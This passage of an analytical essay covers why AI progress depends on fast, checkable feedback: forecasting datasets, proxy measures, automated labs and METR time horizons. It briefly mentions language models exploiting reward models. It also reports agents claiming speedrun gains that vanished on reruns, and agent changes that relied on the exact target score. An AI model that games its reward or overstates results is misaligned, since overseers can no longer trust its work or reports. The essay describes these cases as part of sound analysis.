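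Questions written from news reports are also biased because newspapers report what happened more often than what didn't. One dataset asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this unless it had happened. Some researchers add altered versions of such questions with the opposite answer, but Paleka and colleagues found that weak classifiers could still answer over 80% of one such set correctly.

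Leaked answers in training questions can make a model worse at forecasting. Over 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues selected from the news contained their own answers. A model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions became less accurate, probably because it learned to rely on hints that real questions don't contain. Training on the same number of questions with the leaks removed improved accuracy.

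### Events that move together

Even without leakage, a thousand past outcomes may contain much less information than a thousand independent ones. A single election can affect a year's results on taxes, trade and immigration. A recession can ruin hundreds of business plans at once, including good ones.

Statisticians measure how closely two results move together by their correlation, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always match. If every pair among n results has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent results:

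effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 results and a correlation ρ of 0.05, the effective number is 1,000/50.95, or about 20. A million such results would also have an effective number of about 20, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here. The developer needs events from other periods, with different elections and recessions.

In the Polymarket experiment, Turtel and colleagues simulated a bet of one share on each of the 1,265 test questions. Their model made $52, compared with $39 for o1. If the bets were independent, luck would typically change the total by about $14 in either direction, so the $52 would be hard to explain by chance. But if the bets' results had an average correlation of only 0.01, luck would typically change the total by about $51, nearly as much as the model made.

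Correlated questions can also reward gambling. Suppose every question in a test depends on one evenly balanced election. An honest forecaster gives each question a 50% probability and scores 0.25. A reckless one bets on one party winning and answers every question with certainty. Half the time it scores a perfect 0, and half the time it scores 1, the worst possible. Its average of 0.5 is worse than the honest forecaster's score, but it has an even chance of coming first. Paleka and colleagues warn that the top system in a comparison of many forecasters is therefore likely to look better than it is. Training on events from a single period can create the same problem, because it reinforces whatever bold assumption happened to be right.

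Forecasts of AI progress may contain a shared error of this kind. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems that year. It cites this as one example of forecasters underestimating AI year after year, but some experts count these failures as a single mistake that affected many related questions. On that view, the failures are weaker evidence of bad forecasting than their number suggests.

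### Strategies that won by luck

A backtest takes so little computation that a developer can run thousands of them, and some strategies will do well by chance. If 1,000 worthless strategies have independent results, the best result will on average be about 3.2 standard errors above zero. A single worthless strategy has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing this well, but a researcher who tests 1,000 of them should expect to see such a result.

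Suppose each strategy predicts whether a share price will rise or fall on 1,000 occasions, and each is no more accurate than a coin toss. If the occasions are independent, the best strategy will be right about 55% of the time. If they are so correlated that they amount to only 20 independent occasions, it will be right roughly 85% of the time. An investor who chose that strategy for its record would expect large profits but would, on average, only break even before trading costs.

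ForecastBench illustrates the need to correct for repeated tests. By August 2026 it had tested 527 forecasters, and for questions from prediction markets it gave them the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of them did worse than that price. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. The two that came closest were an AI system and the median superforecaster. A forecaster could match the market by copying its price, so parity between AI systems and superforecasters on these questions doesn't prove that either can find what the market has missed.

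Hindustan Times reports that one of the developers of the forecasting firm Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, another prediction market. That is roughly the return from winning 16 double-or-nothing bets in a row, which about one gambler in 65,000 would do by chance. He may well be skilled, but his return was the sixth best in Kalshi's history, and in a market with enough traders, a few will make that much by luck.

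The usual protection is to set aside some later events, choose a strategy without looking at them, and test it on them once. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends repeating this over successive periods and subtracting realistic trading costs. Paleka and colleagues add that the forecast dates must move too, so that a lucky guess about one election can't help in every period. These precautions use up data quickly. A company that makes one major strategic decision a year has 20 to learn from after two decades, or 15 if it sets five aside for testing.

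Training also searches through many possible strategies, since every update changes how the model forecasts. Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once because it overfitted severely when it saw questions again, learning what had happened instead of how to predict it. Programming exercises also lose some value with repetition, but developers can replace them with new ones, which they can't do with the events of a past year.

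### Decisions that history did not test

The most serious limit of past outcomes is that they show only the results of what people did. Suppose a company raised its price from $10 to $12 in 2023 and sold 9,000 units. A developer can exactly score a model's forecast of sales at $12, because the forecast had no effect on the customers. If another model recommends charging $15, the developer can't score the recommendation, because nobody knows how many units the company would have sold at that price. It is therefore much easier to use past outcomes to train a model to forecast than to train one to make management decisions.

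A forecaster can help a manager by predicting what would happen under each option. AI systems seem to be worse at these conditional forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found this in a test about a year ago, according to Astral Codex Ten, and the experts interviewed there think AI systems still trail top superforecasters on such questions. A conditional forecast can be scored against past events only if its condition came true, so when two forecasts have opposite conditions, one of them can't be checked.

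A correct conditional forecast can also suggest the wrong decision. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a forecaster who says in 2025 that a bad economy in 2027 is more likely if the Democrats win the 2026 election. The forecast could be accurate because a bad economy in 2026 would help the Democrats win and then continue into 2027. Voters could not learn from it whether electing Democrats harms the economy.

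One response is to split the forecast into many cases. If a model estimates the outcome separately for every combination of ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the country is at war or already in recession, it can compare election results within otherwise similar cases. Ten conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for an AI. At least one company does something like this. No study has tested how well the method works, and it can fail if the forecaster leaves out a condition that matters.

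The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation, to test whether AI systems can forecast the effects of decisions. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on as many times as they like, which lets them measure the decision's effect directly. The experiment should show whether a model mistakes outcomes that merely accompany a decision for effects of it, but researchers can't replay the real economy to confirm that the result holds there too.

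### Reweighting past decisions

Records can provide some evidence about a new way of making decisions if the old way sometimes made the same choices. In the hypothetical clinic from earlier, treatment A would cure 55% of all patients and treatment B would cure 50%. The table shows the outcomes for 1,000 patients, half of them severe cases, if the clinic's doctors gave A to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

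| Treatment | Mild cases cured | Severe cases cured | Recorded cure rate | Rate after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 of 100 | 160 of 400 | 46% | 55% |
| B | 260 of 400 | 35 of 100 | 59% | 50% |

B looks 13 points better in the raw records because its patients were healthier to begin with. Importance weighting corrects for this by weighting each patient by the inverse of their chance of receiving the treatment they got. Mild cases had a 20% chance of receiving A, so each one who received it counts five times. Severe cases had an 80% chance, so each counts 1.25 times. A cured 70 mild and 160 severe patients, so the weighted number of cures is 70 × 5 + 160 × 1.25 = 550 out of 1,000, which is the true rate.

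More generally, if the old decision-maker chose action a in situation x with probability μ(a|x), and a new one would choose it with probability π(a|x), the estimated average result of the new one is:

(1/n) Σ [π(a|x) / μ(a|x)] × r

Here r is the recorded result and the sum covers all n records. The estimate is correct on average if two conditions hold. First, the records must include everything that influenced both the choice and the result. If the clinic had not recorded how ill its patients were, nobody could have calculated the weights. Second, the old decision-maker must have sometimes chosen every action the new one would choose. For example, a company that has never charged $15 has no sales at that price to reweight.

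Online shops that pick discounts at random satisfy both conditions, because they know the exact probability of each offer. Chief executives rarely choose acquisitions at random, so a developer has to estimate the probabilities from a few dozen decisions, many made for reasons nobody recorded.

Importance weighting also breaks down when success depends on a long sequence of decisions. The weight for the whole sequence is the product of the weights for its steps, and products of many numbers vary enormously. Suppose the old manager chose between two options with equal probability at every step, and the new one would choose the first option 60% of the time. Each step then has a weight of 1.2 or 0.8. The average of the squared weights is (1.44 + 0.64)/2 = 1.04 for one step and 1.04^T for T steps. Dividing the number of records by this average gives roughly the number of equally weighted records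 that would be as informative:

| Decisions in each record | Average squared weight | What 10,000 records are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | About 9,600 |
| 10 | 1.48 | About 6,800 |
| 100 | 51 | About 200 |
| 250 | 18,000 | Less than one |

After 250 decisions, a few records with huge weights determine the estimate, even though the new manager in this example differs only slightly from the old one. If the new manager always chose the first option, only records in which the old one did the same would count. For sequences of 20 decisions, that is about one record in a million.

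Developers can cap the largest weights, though this biases the estimate towards the old manager's results, or they can consider only small changes. GRPO does both, since its ratio ρ is an importance weight for a single word and its clip function removes the gain from moving that ratio far from 1. The language model can then write new answers and receive new scores, so many small changes can add up to a large one. A company working from old records has to wait for customers to respond to each small change before it can collect new results.

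## Getting slow experimental results sooner

When no record shows what a new action would do, researchers have to try it and wait for the result. They can shorten the wait by using an earlier measurement in place of the final result, or by automating the experiment so that each round takes less time.

### Proxy measures

A proxy measure is an early measurement that replaces a late result. Cancer researchers, for example, use tumour size as a proxy for survival.

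A proxy is reliable if the action affects the final outcome only through the proxy. Suppose smaller classes raise pupils' later earnings only by raising their test scores. Two pupils with the same scores and background then have the same expected earnings, whatever the size of their classes. But if small classes also teach pupils to cooperate, and this helps them at work, test scores miss part of the effect. The statistician Ross Prentice stated the condition formally in 1989:

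P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Here W is the treatment, S the proxy and Y the final outcome. Once we know the proxy, knowing whether somebody received the treatment doesn't help us predict the outcome any better.

One proxy rarely captures every route from an action to its result, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They use an experiment that has produced only early results, together with older records that contain both early and final results for other people. The method has three steps:

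1. In the older records, estimate the average final outcome for people with each combination of early results and background. This estimate is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treated group's.

Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older records, each extra point in mathematics goes with a 0.5-percentage-point higher chance of finishing school, and each point in reading with 0.25. The estimated effect on finishing school is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.5 percentage points. The method also assumes that early results predict final outcomes equally well in both groups of people, a condition called comparability.

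Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. A randomised trial in Riverside had 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group. The programme raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the later Riverside results and tried to recover this figure from early employment, earnings and welfare payments. They built the index from the records of 13,725 people in three other places.

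| Quarters of early results | Average effect on employment so far (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so simply projecting the first six quarters forward would have given an estimate nearly twice the true figure. With the same six quarters of results, the index came within 0.3 points of the true figure, seven and a half years early. But with only one quarter of results, the index was less accurate than the simple projection. Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough because they already knew the nine-year result, which a researcher evaluating a new programme would not know.

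Athey and colleagues also used the full data to check their assumptions. After six quarters, the programme had almost no effect on employment beyond what the proxies captured, as Prentice's condition requires. The comparability assumption failed, because people in Riverside worked slightly less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early results, but the estimate was still close. Without Prentice's condition, however, the six quarters of data are consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Most of the precision therefore comes from an assumption that nobody can test until the final results arrive. Athey and colleagues propose a library of proxies that have correctly predicted long-term results in past experiments. Building it would still require waiting for the long-term results of a few experiments before later ones could rely on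 the proxies.

### Heart drugs that improved the proxy

People who have survived a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often beat prematurely. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats. The *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial noted that it was unknown whether suppressing the beats reduced the risk of death. The researchers selected patients whose premature beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned 755 to one of the two drugs and 743 to a placebo.

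After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 (3.5%) on the placebo, and the researchers stopped both drugs early. The drugs must have raised the risk of death in some way other than through premature beats, but the researchers could not say how.

A surrogate index would have missed the danger. Suppose older records showed that 5% of patients with many premature beats died within ten months, compared with 2% of those with few. The index would have predicted that the drugs would save three lives per hundred patients, but they caused almost five extra deaths per hundred. The patients with few premature beats in those records had few naturally, so their survival rate can't be used to estimate the harm a drug might do while suppressing the beats.

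Training an AI system on a proxy adds to the risk. If developers rewarded a system for finding drugs that suppress premature heartbeats, it would learn to find the strongest suppressors regardless of their other effects, much as language models learn to exploit a reward model.

The trial's result can also mislead when people apply it too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the warning about flecainide to patients with other heart conditions without direct evidence that the drug harmed them.

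### Small models as proxies for large ones

AI researchers often test an idea on a small model before paying to train a large one. Finding out how well a training method works on a leading model may take millions of dollars of computing (METR, 2026). Small tests can work well. Muon, a method for updating a network's adjustable numbers, began in the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and many developers have since adopted it. But Prentice's condition also applies to small tests, and a change that saves time on a small model may interfere with something that only matters in a large one.

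METR used the speedrun to measure an AI agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people only below that budget. METR estimated that each 1% gain costs $2,500 when people do the work, because interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates suggested it takes about 16 hours. Each of the six AI models worked alone for up to five days with 32 GPUs, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds.

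Identical training runs vary slightly in speed, so the fastest of many variants may be fastest only by luck. METR had told the agents to confirm promising results with eight runs. Afterwards it reran each solution that an agent had reported as an improvement at least 40 times, and the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The gains of the best two models remained, with expenditure horizons of $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

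These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120 if people needed $1,000 for each 1% improvement, and rise to $14,400 if they needed $10,000. The Decoder notes that METR did not test several newer models.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that produced about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. He rejected some changes that relied on the exact target score, such as switching off part of the training just before the model reached it. He thought much of the rest adjusted settings in ways that would be less useful for other models. So we may learn little about how to train a large model, even from the gains that remained in METR's reruns.

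Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most of the agents' runs. The two human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, and one of them told METR that the bottleneck was ideas. More computing power would speed up the agents' tests, but it would not necessarily give them better ideas.

### Why AlphaEvolve needs an automatic evaluator

AlphaEvolve, the Google system Wei used as his main example, keeps a population of programs that each represent a possible solution (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). A language model writes new versions, and an evaluator scores each one within a fixed time limit. The best are used to produce the next generation. The user normally has to supply the evaluator, which Google Cloud calls the "ground truth".

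Without a score, the system can't select which programs to keep. Scores must also arrive quickly because the search needs many of them. If 10,000 programs each take ten minutes to score, 100 computers can finish in about 17 hours. If a person has to study each program for an hour, scoring them all takes about five years of full-time work. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a related system that requires each evaluation to finish within a limited time, such as minutes or hours. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes that this approach works only in the parts of science that have evaluators.

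A user can sometimes create an evaluator for a problem that lacks one, but it may take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions. The evaluator may also be only a proxy for what the user wants to measure. Google Cloud suggests using AlphaEvolve to plan delivery routes or to make a protein more stable. A computer can calculate a route's length exactly, but it can only predict a protein's stability, and a laboratory still has to check the prediction.

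### A language model in charge of a robotic laboratory

Robots can bring physical experiments into the same kind of loop. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how GPT-5 designed plates of tiny reactions, each testing 78 mixtures four times. A program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. The robots then mixed the ingredients, usually left them for about 20 hours and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each mixture had produced. GPT-5 read the results and designed the next round.

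Six rounds tested 29,527 mixtures in six months. The last three took two months, or about 20 days each. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published result, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Another group reported the $698 figure, so differences between the laboratories may account for part of the improvement.

Human help makes GPT-5's contribution hard to isolate. After the first round, repeated tests of the same mixture gave widely different results, so Ginkgo's staff changed some of the ingredient solutions to make the robots' measurements more consistent. Before the fourth round, they improved the cell contents and the DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis software and the paper reporting the previous best result. Costs then fell sharply, but nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists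 and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, also cautions against crediting AI with all the gains.

The fast test was an imperfect proxy. Reactions in the small wells get less oxygen than reactions in test tubes and usually make much less protein. Of the six best mixtures that Smith and colleagues list, the cheapest in tubes had the lowest yield in the wells, and the one with the highest yield in the wells was the second most expensive in tubes. Some of the well measurements were very noisy, which may explain part of the mismatch. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) also acknowledges that the results may not apply to other products. When the researchers tried to make twelve other proteins with one of the mixtures, they could detect only nine.

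Automation worked here because the reaction takes less than a day and a machine can measure the result. But a thousand rounds of 20 days would take about 55 years, so a laboratory like this suits a model that already knows enough chemistry to make progress in a few rounds. Robots can also do little to speed up a process that is slow in itself, such as the growth of a tumour or the appearance of side effects in a group of patients.

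### A ten-year drug programme

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, eight of them in clinical trials. If AI makes everything except the trials ten times as fast, the other two years shrink to 0.2, and the total is:

8 + 2/10 = 8.2 years

The programme finishes only 18% sooner. The trials alone take eight years, so the programme would still take that long even if the other work took no time. To finish in five years, the company would also have to cut the trials to 4.8 years.

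A good proxy could give results sooner. If an early measurement reliably replaced survival and shortened the trials to three years, the total time would fall to 3.2 years. But regulators or doctors can do harm by trusting a proxy too soon, as happened with the heart drugs.

AI could also make the trials more productive. If one drug in ten now succeeds in trials and better design raises that to one in five, the same number of trials yields twice as many useful drugs, though each drug still takes just as long to reach patients.

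### Theories that took centuries to test

A drug trial has an agreed end point, but Dwarkesh Patel argues that major scientific theories often have none, and that scientists accept some of them long before a decisive test. If the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Ancient astronomers saw no shift and rejected the idea. Friedrich Bessel first measured the shift in 1838, long after astronomers had accepted that the Earth moves.

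When Copernicus published his theory in 1543, it predicted the planets' positions no better than Ptolemy's ancient model, which put the Earth at the centre. Its advantage became clear only after Kepler replaced the circular orbits with ellipses and Newton explained them by gravity. A training program that rewarded accurate predictions in 1543 would not have favoured Copernicus's theory.

Patel also points out that the same reasoning can succeed in one case and fail in another. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier calculated that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he said. Mercury strayed too, so astronomers looked for another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. Patel concludes that developers cannot easily train AI to make conceptual breakthroughs,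 and that science needs researchers who stubbornly pursue ideas that the evidence does not yet favour.

The reply is that most scientific work consists of smaller steps that researchers can check much sooner. Smith and colleagues hope that automated laboratories will do more of what the historian Thomas Kuhn called "normal science", meaning research within an accepted theory. Finding a cheaper protein mixture is an example. Even Patel's examples include quick checks. Astronomers found Neptune on the first night they searched with Le Verrier's prediction.

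Old data can sometimes test a new theory quickly as well. Astronomers had measured the anomaly in Mercury's orbit decades before 1915, so Einstein could compare his theory with it as soon as he had done the calculation. But a developer who rewarded a model for explaining the anomaly in 1900 would also have rewarded it for inventing the planet Vulcan, because a planet with the right mass and orbit would have explained the anomaly equally well.

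## Which tasks AI has improved at fastest

If fast, exact feedback drives progress, AI should have improved faster at tasks that a computer can check than at tasks that call for judgement. To test this, researchers need to measure progress on both kinds of task on the same scale. A rise from 40% to 60% on a mathematics test may represent far more or far less progress than the same rise on a test of legal advice, because the two tests have different mixes of easy and hard questions.

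### How METR turns success rates into hours

METR's time horizon uses the time a skilled person needs as a common unit. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about four hours, which fits a β of 1. On that curve, the model completes 94% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

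In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that METR's chart covers only software. The curve for Mythos implies a horizon of about 50 minutes at 95% success and ten minutes at 99%, but Marcus notes that there are no data at those levels. The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain, because in January METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

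METR's original data showed the horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Recent estimates are closer to four months.

### Time horizons in mathematics and computer use

In 2025 METR applied the same method to tests from other fields. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software (METR, 2026), but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model that could handle 100-minute software tasks could handle visual computer tasks of only one to two and a half minutes. METR also gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

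Slow feedback doesn't explain why AI is weak at using computers or making coffee, since anyone can check the results within minutes. METR attributes part of the gap in computer use to poor perception. The difficulty of copying websites and kitchens for training may also contribute to these weaknesses.

AI can also improve quickly at tasks where its horizon is short. METR's 2025 comparison found that the horizon for visual computer use was growing about as fast as the one for software. With both doubling every four months, a gap of 40 to 100 times keeps computer use about two years behind. Wei's law is about how easily AI learns a task, so it predicts differences in pace. On this evidence, AI was much less skilled at computer use than at programming but was improving at a similar pace.

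The time a task takes a person may not always be a good measure of how hard it is for AI. On SWE-Lancer, a test built from paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. METR would have expected models to fail more often on the expensive jobs, because price should roughly reflect how many hours an engineer needs. It has no explanation for why they didn't.

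### Tasks that call for judgement

On 20 November 2026 METR published a broader comparison, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that matter for automating AI research but can't be checked automatically. The time horizon on the checkable tasks kept growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

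Models did worse on the tasks that required judgement. In one, they designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments less well than humans did.

These two tasks help separate the effect of latency from that of verifiability. A researcher can read a proposed test and score it the same day, so a model wouldn't have to wait years for feedback. But two competent researchers may disagree about the score, and no program can settle which is right. The weak results suggest that low verifiability can be a problem even when feedback is fairly quick.

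METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests a year before it rated newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". That is a clear improvement, but nobody can convert it into a doubling time to compare with the one for software. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, which is hard to reconcile with a rating above the bar unless a test can clear the bar without being useful. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

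### Science questions with and without short answers

FrontierScience, a science test that OpenAI published in December 2025, has two parts. The Olympiad part has 100 difficult questions with short answers, such as a number or a formula. The Research part has 60 problems of the kind a scientist with a doctorate might meet during a project, and a language model grades each answer against a ten-point rubric. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2, the best model at the time, got 77% of the Olympiad questions right but only 25% of the Research problems.

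The scoring exaggerates the difference because an answer to a Research problem counts as correct only if it earns at least seven of the ten points. If each point is a separate item and a model has the same chance of earning each one, a model that averages 54% of the points will reach seven only about 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 may therefore have earned more than half of the points on the Research problems.

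The questions also differ in length and subject matter, so verifiability may not be the only cause of the remaining gap. OpenAI discarded some questions that its own models answered correctly, which makes comparisons with other companies' models less fair. The scores are for models from late 2025 and don't show how quickly each skill improved. OpenAI gives a trend for the older, multiple-choice GPQA, on which the score rose from 39% for GPT-4 in November 2023 to 92% for GPT-5.2 two years later, but there is no comparable history for the Research problems.

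### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers actually give to coding agents. It estimates that between March and October, the share that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

The rates for different kinds of work don't simply depend on how easily the work can be verified. Some figures in the table come directly from OpenAI. The others are from its report, as given in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Communication, analysis and infrastructure are broad categories, so they may overlap with the narrower tasks. The last column is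 a rough judgement.

| Work | Success without help | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Fairly high, since most faults show up later in the run |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | Moderate |
| Communication | 69% | Low, since readers differ |
| Analysis | 58% | Moderate |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | High for whether it works, low for how well it will last |
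| Launching training runs | 35% | High, since the run starts or fails |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% | Low, since hidden flaws are common |
| Code for inference (running finished models for users) | 25% | High, since a computer can compare outputs and measure speed |

Agents succeed least often at inference code, even though its results should be among the easiest to check, and they do well at communication, which has no exact check. Task length could explain part of this. If monitoring usually takes 20 minutes and inference code usually takes two days, agents will do better at monitoring regardless of the feedback. Inference code also depends on a company's private software and expensive hardware, so developers may have few training exercises that resemble it, and without those exercises, a model can't benefit from how easy the results are to check.

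Success may also be judged more strictly on some tasks than on others. A broken server is obvious, but a colleague may accept a mediocre summary without noticing what it left out. High success rates on hard-to-check work can therefore reflect lenient checking. According to TechRadar, work that agents appear to have finished can still contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Researchers at OpenAI still consider themselves better than the agents at choosing which ideas to pursue. This fits the prediction, because the value of a research direction takes months to appear. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that as recently as August, researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación*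 (2026) reports that pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. This shift within two months suggests that the agents' weakness may not last.

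Anthropic has released less detail. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Naam's argument that real work lags behind the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses internal figures like these to argue against METR's chart. He calculates an 80% time horizon of about nine minutes for research tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He finds that the horizons METR's chart would imply for current models are 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He also argues that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the chart would predict.

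Much of the gap could come from different definitions of human time. METR's task lengths are based on how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's researchers are experts in their own projects, and if they are ten times faster, the gap at OpenAI would shrink from a factor of 33 to about three.

Naam's benchmark figure is an estimate. He starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests, and uses a rule of thumb that every five-point rise doubles the 80% horizon. An error of five points would double or halve the gap. He also adjusted OpenAI's success rates for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools, but he says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions.

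His conclusion about growth depends heavily on the success rate he chose. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two published success rates for each month, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths, gives these rough results:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

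The length of real tasks that the agents could complete with 50% success grew almost as fast as it did for METR's models on its benchmark, but the length they could complete with 80% success hardly grew. The two results differ because β, which measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer, fell from 1.0 to about 0.66. The agents improved a great deal on long tasks, but the curve implies that they still fail fairly often on short ones. The 80% figures are less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those used in the calculation.

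Some short tasks may fail for reasons that have little to do with skill, such as an unclear request. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The rates would understate progress if researchers gave agents only harder work as the models improved, and overstate it if they learned which tasks agents do well. Google published figures for only one period, so they show no trend.

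Even a correct version of Naam's argument wouldn't isolate the effect of verifiability, because METR's original tasks differ from ordinary work in ways besides automatic scoring. Witkin notes that they involve no other agents, put little pressure on resources and rarely penalize mistakes. Any of these differences might make models do worse at real work.

### Other reasons why coding and mathematics might lead

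A rival explanation for AI's fast progress in programming is the enormous amount of code on the internet. This probably explains some of the early progress, but by the same reasoning, models should also write excellent prose, since ordinary prose is even more abundant. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196* (2026), calls AI writing "remarkably bad" the same week he celebrates its mathematical proofs. That is one reader's opinion, though many others share it.

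Formal mathematics is a better test because models had so little of it to copy. Lean's main library had about two million lines in 2025, while the original proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 17.4 million. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines. Models had much more informal mathematics to learn from, which must have helped, but they became very good at writing Lean despite the shortage of Lean code. Training text may therefore affect a model's starting level more than how fast it improves afterwards.

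Developers also strongly want tools that help them build AI. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. In a survey, researchers said they would give up 30% of their team's computing to keep their coding agents for three months. In a separate question, they said they would give up 40% of its staff. Because these tools are so valuable to AI companies, they will spend heavily on making their models better at code.

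This explanation does not account well for progress in mathematics, since an AI company has little practical use for a theorem about prime numbers. It also fits poorly with OpenAI's table, where agents do badly at inference code and training environments, even though such a company needs both.

Epoch AI offers some evidence that developers' effort matters separately from verifiability. It found a recent speed-up in AI progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that a computer also scores automatically. Models taking this test can't use external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on that setup, which may be why progress didn't accelerate. The evidence is thin because there is only about a year of results from before the change in training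 methods.

The effects of effort and verifiability are hard to separate. A developer choosing between two equally profitable skills will usually train the one that is easy to check automatically, because training is more likely to work. Heavy investment in programming is therefore partly a result of fast feedback, rather than a separate explanation for AI's progress.

Demand from customers is another possible cause. Companies pay well for programming, but they also pay lawyers, doctors and management consultants, and hardly anyone pays for proofs in number theory. Demand may explain why AI companies put so much effort into code, but not why AI improved as quickly at mathematics. To test this explanation, researchers would need to know how much developers spend on training for each field, which companies rarely disclose.

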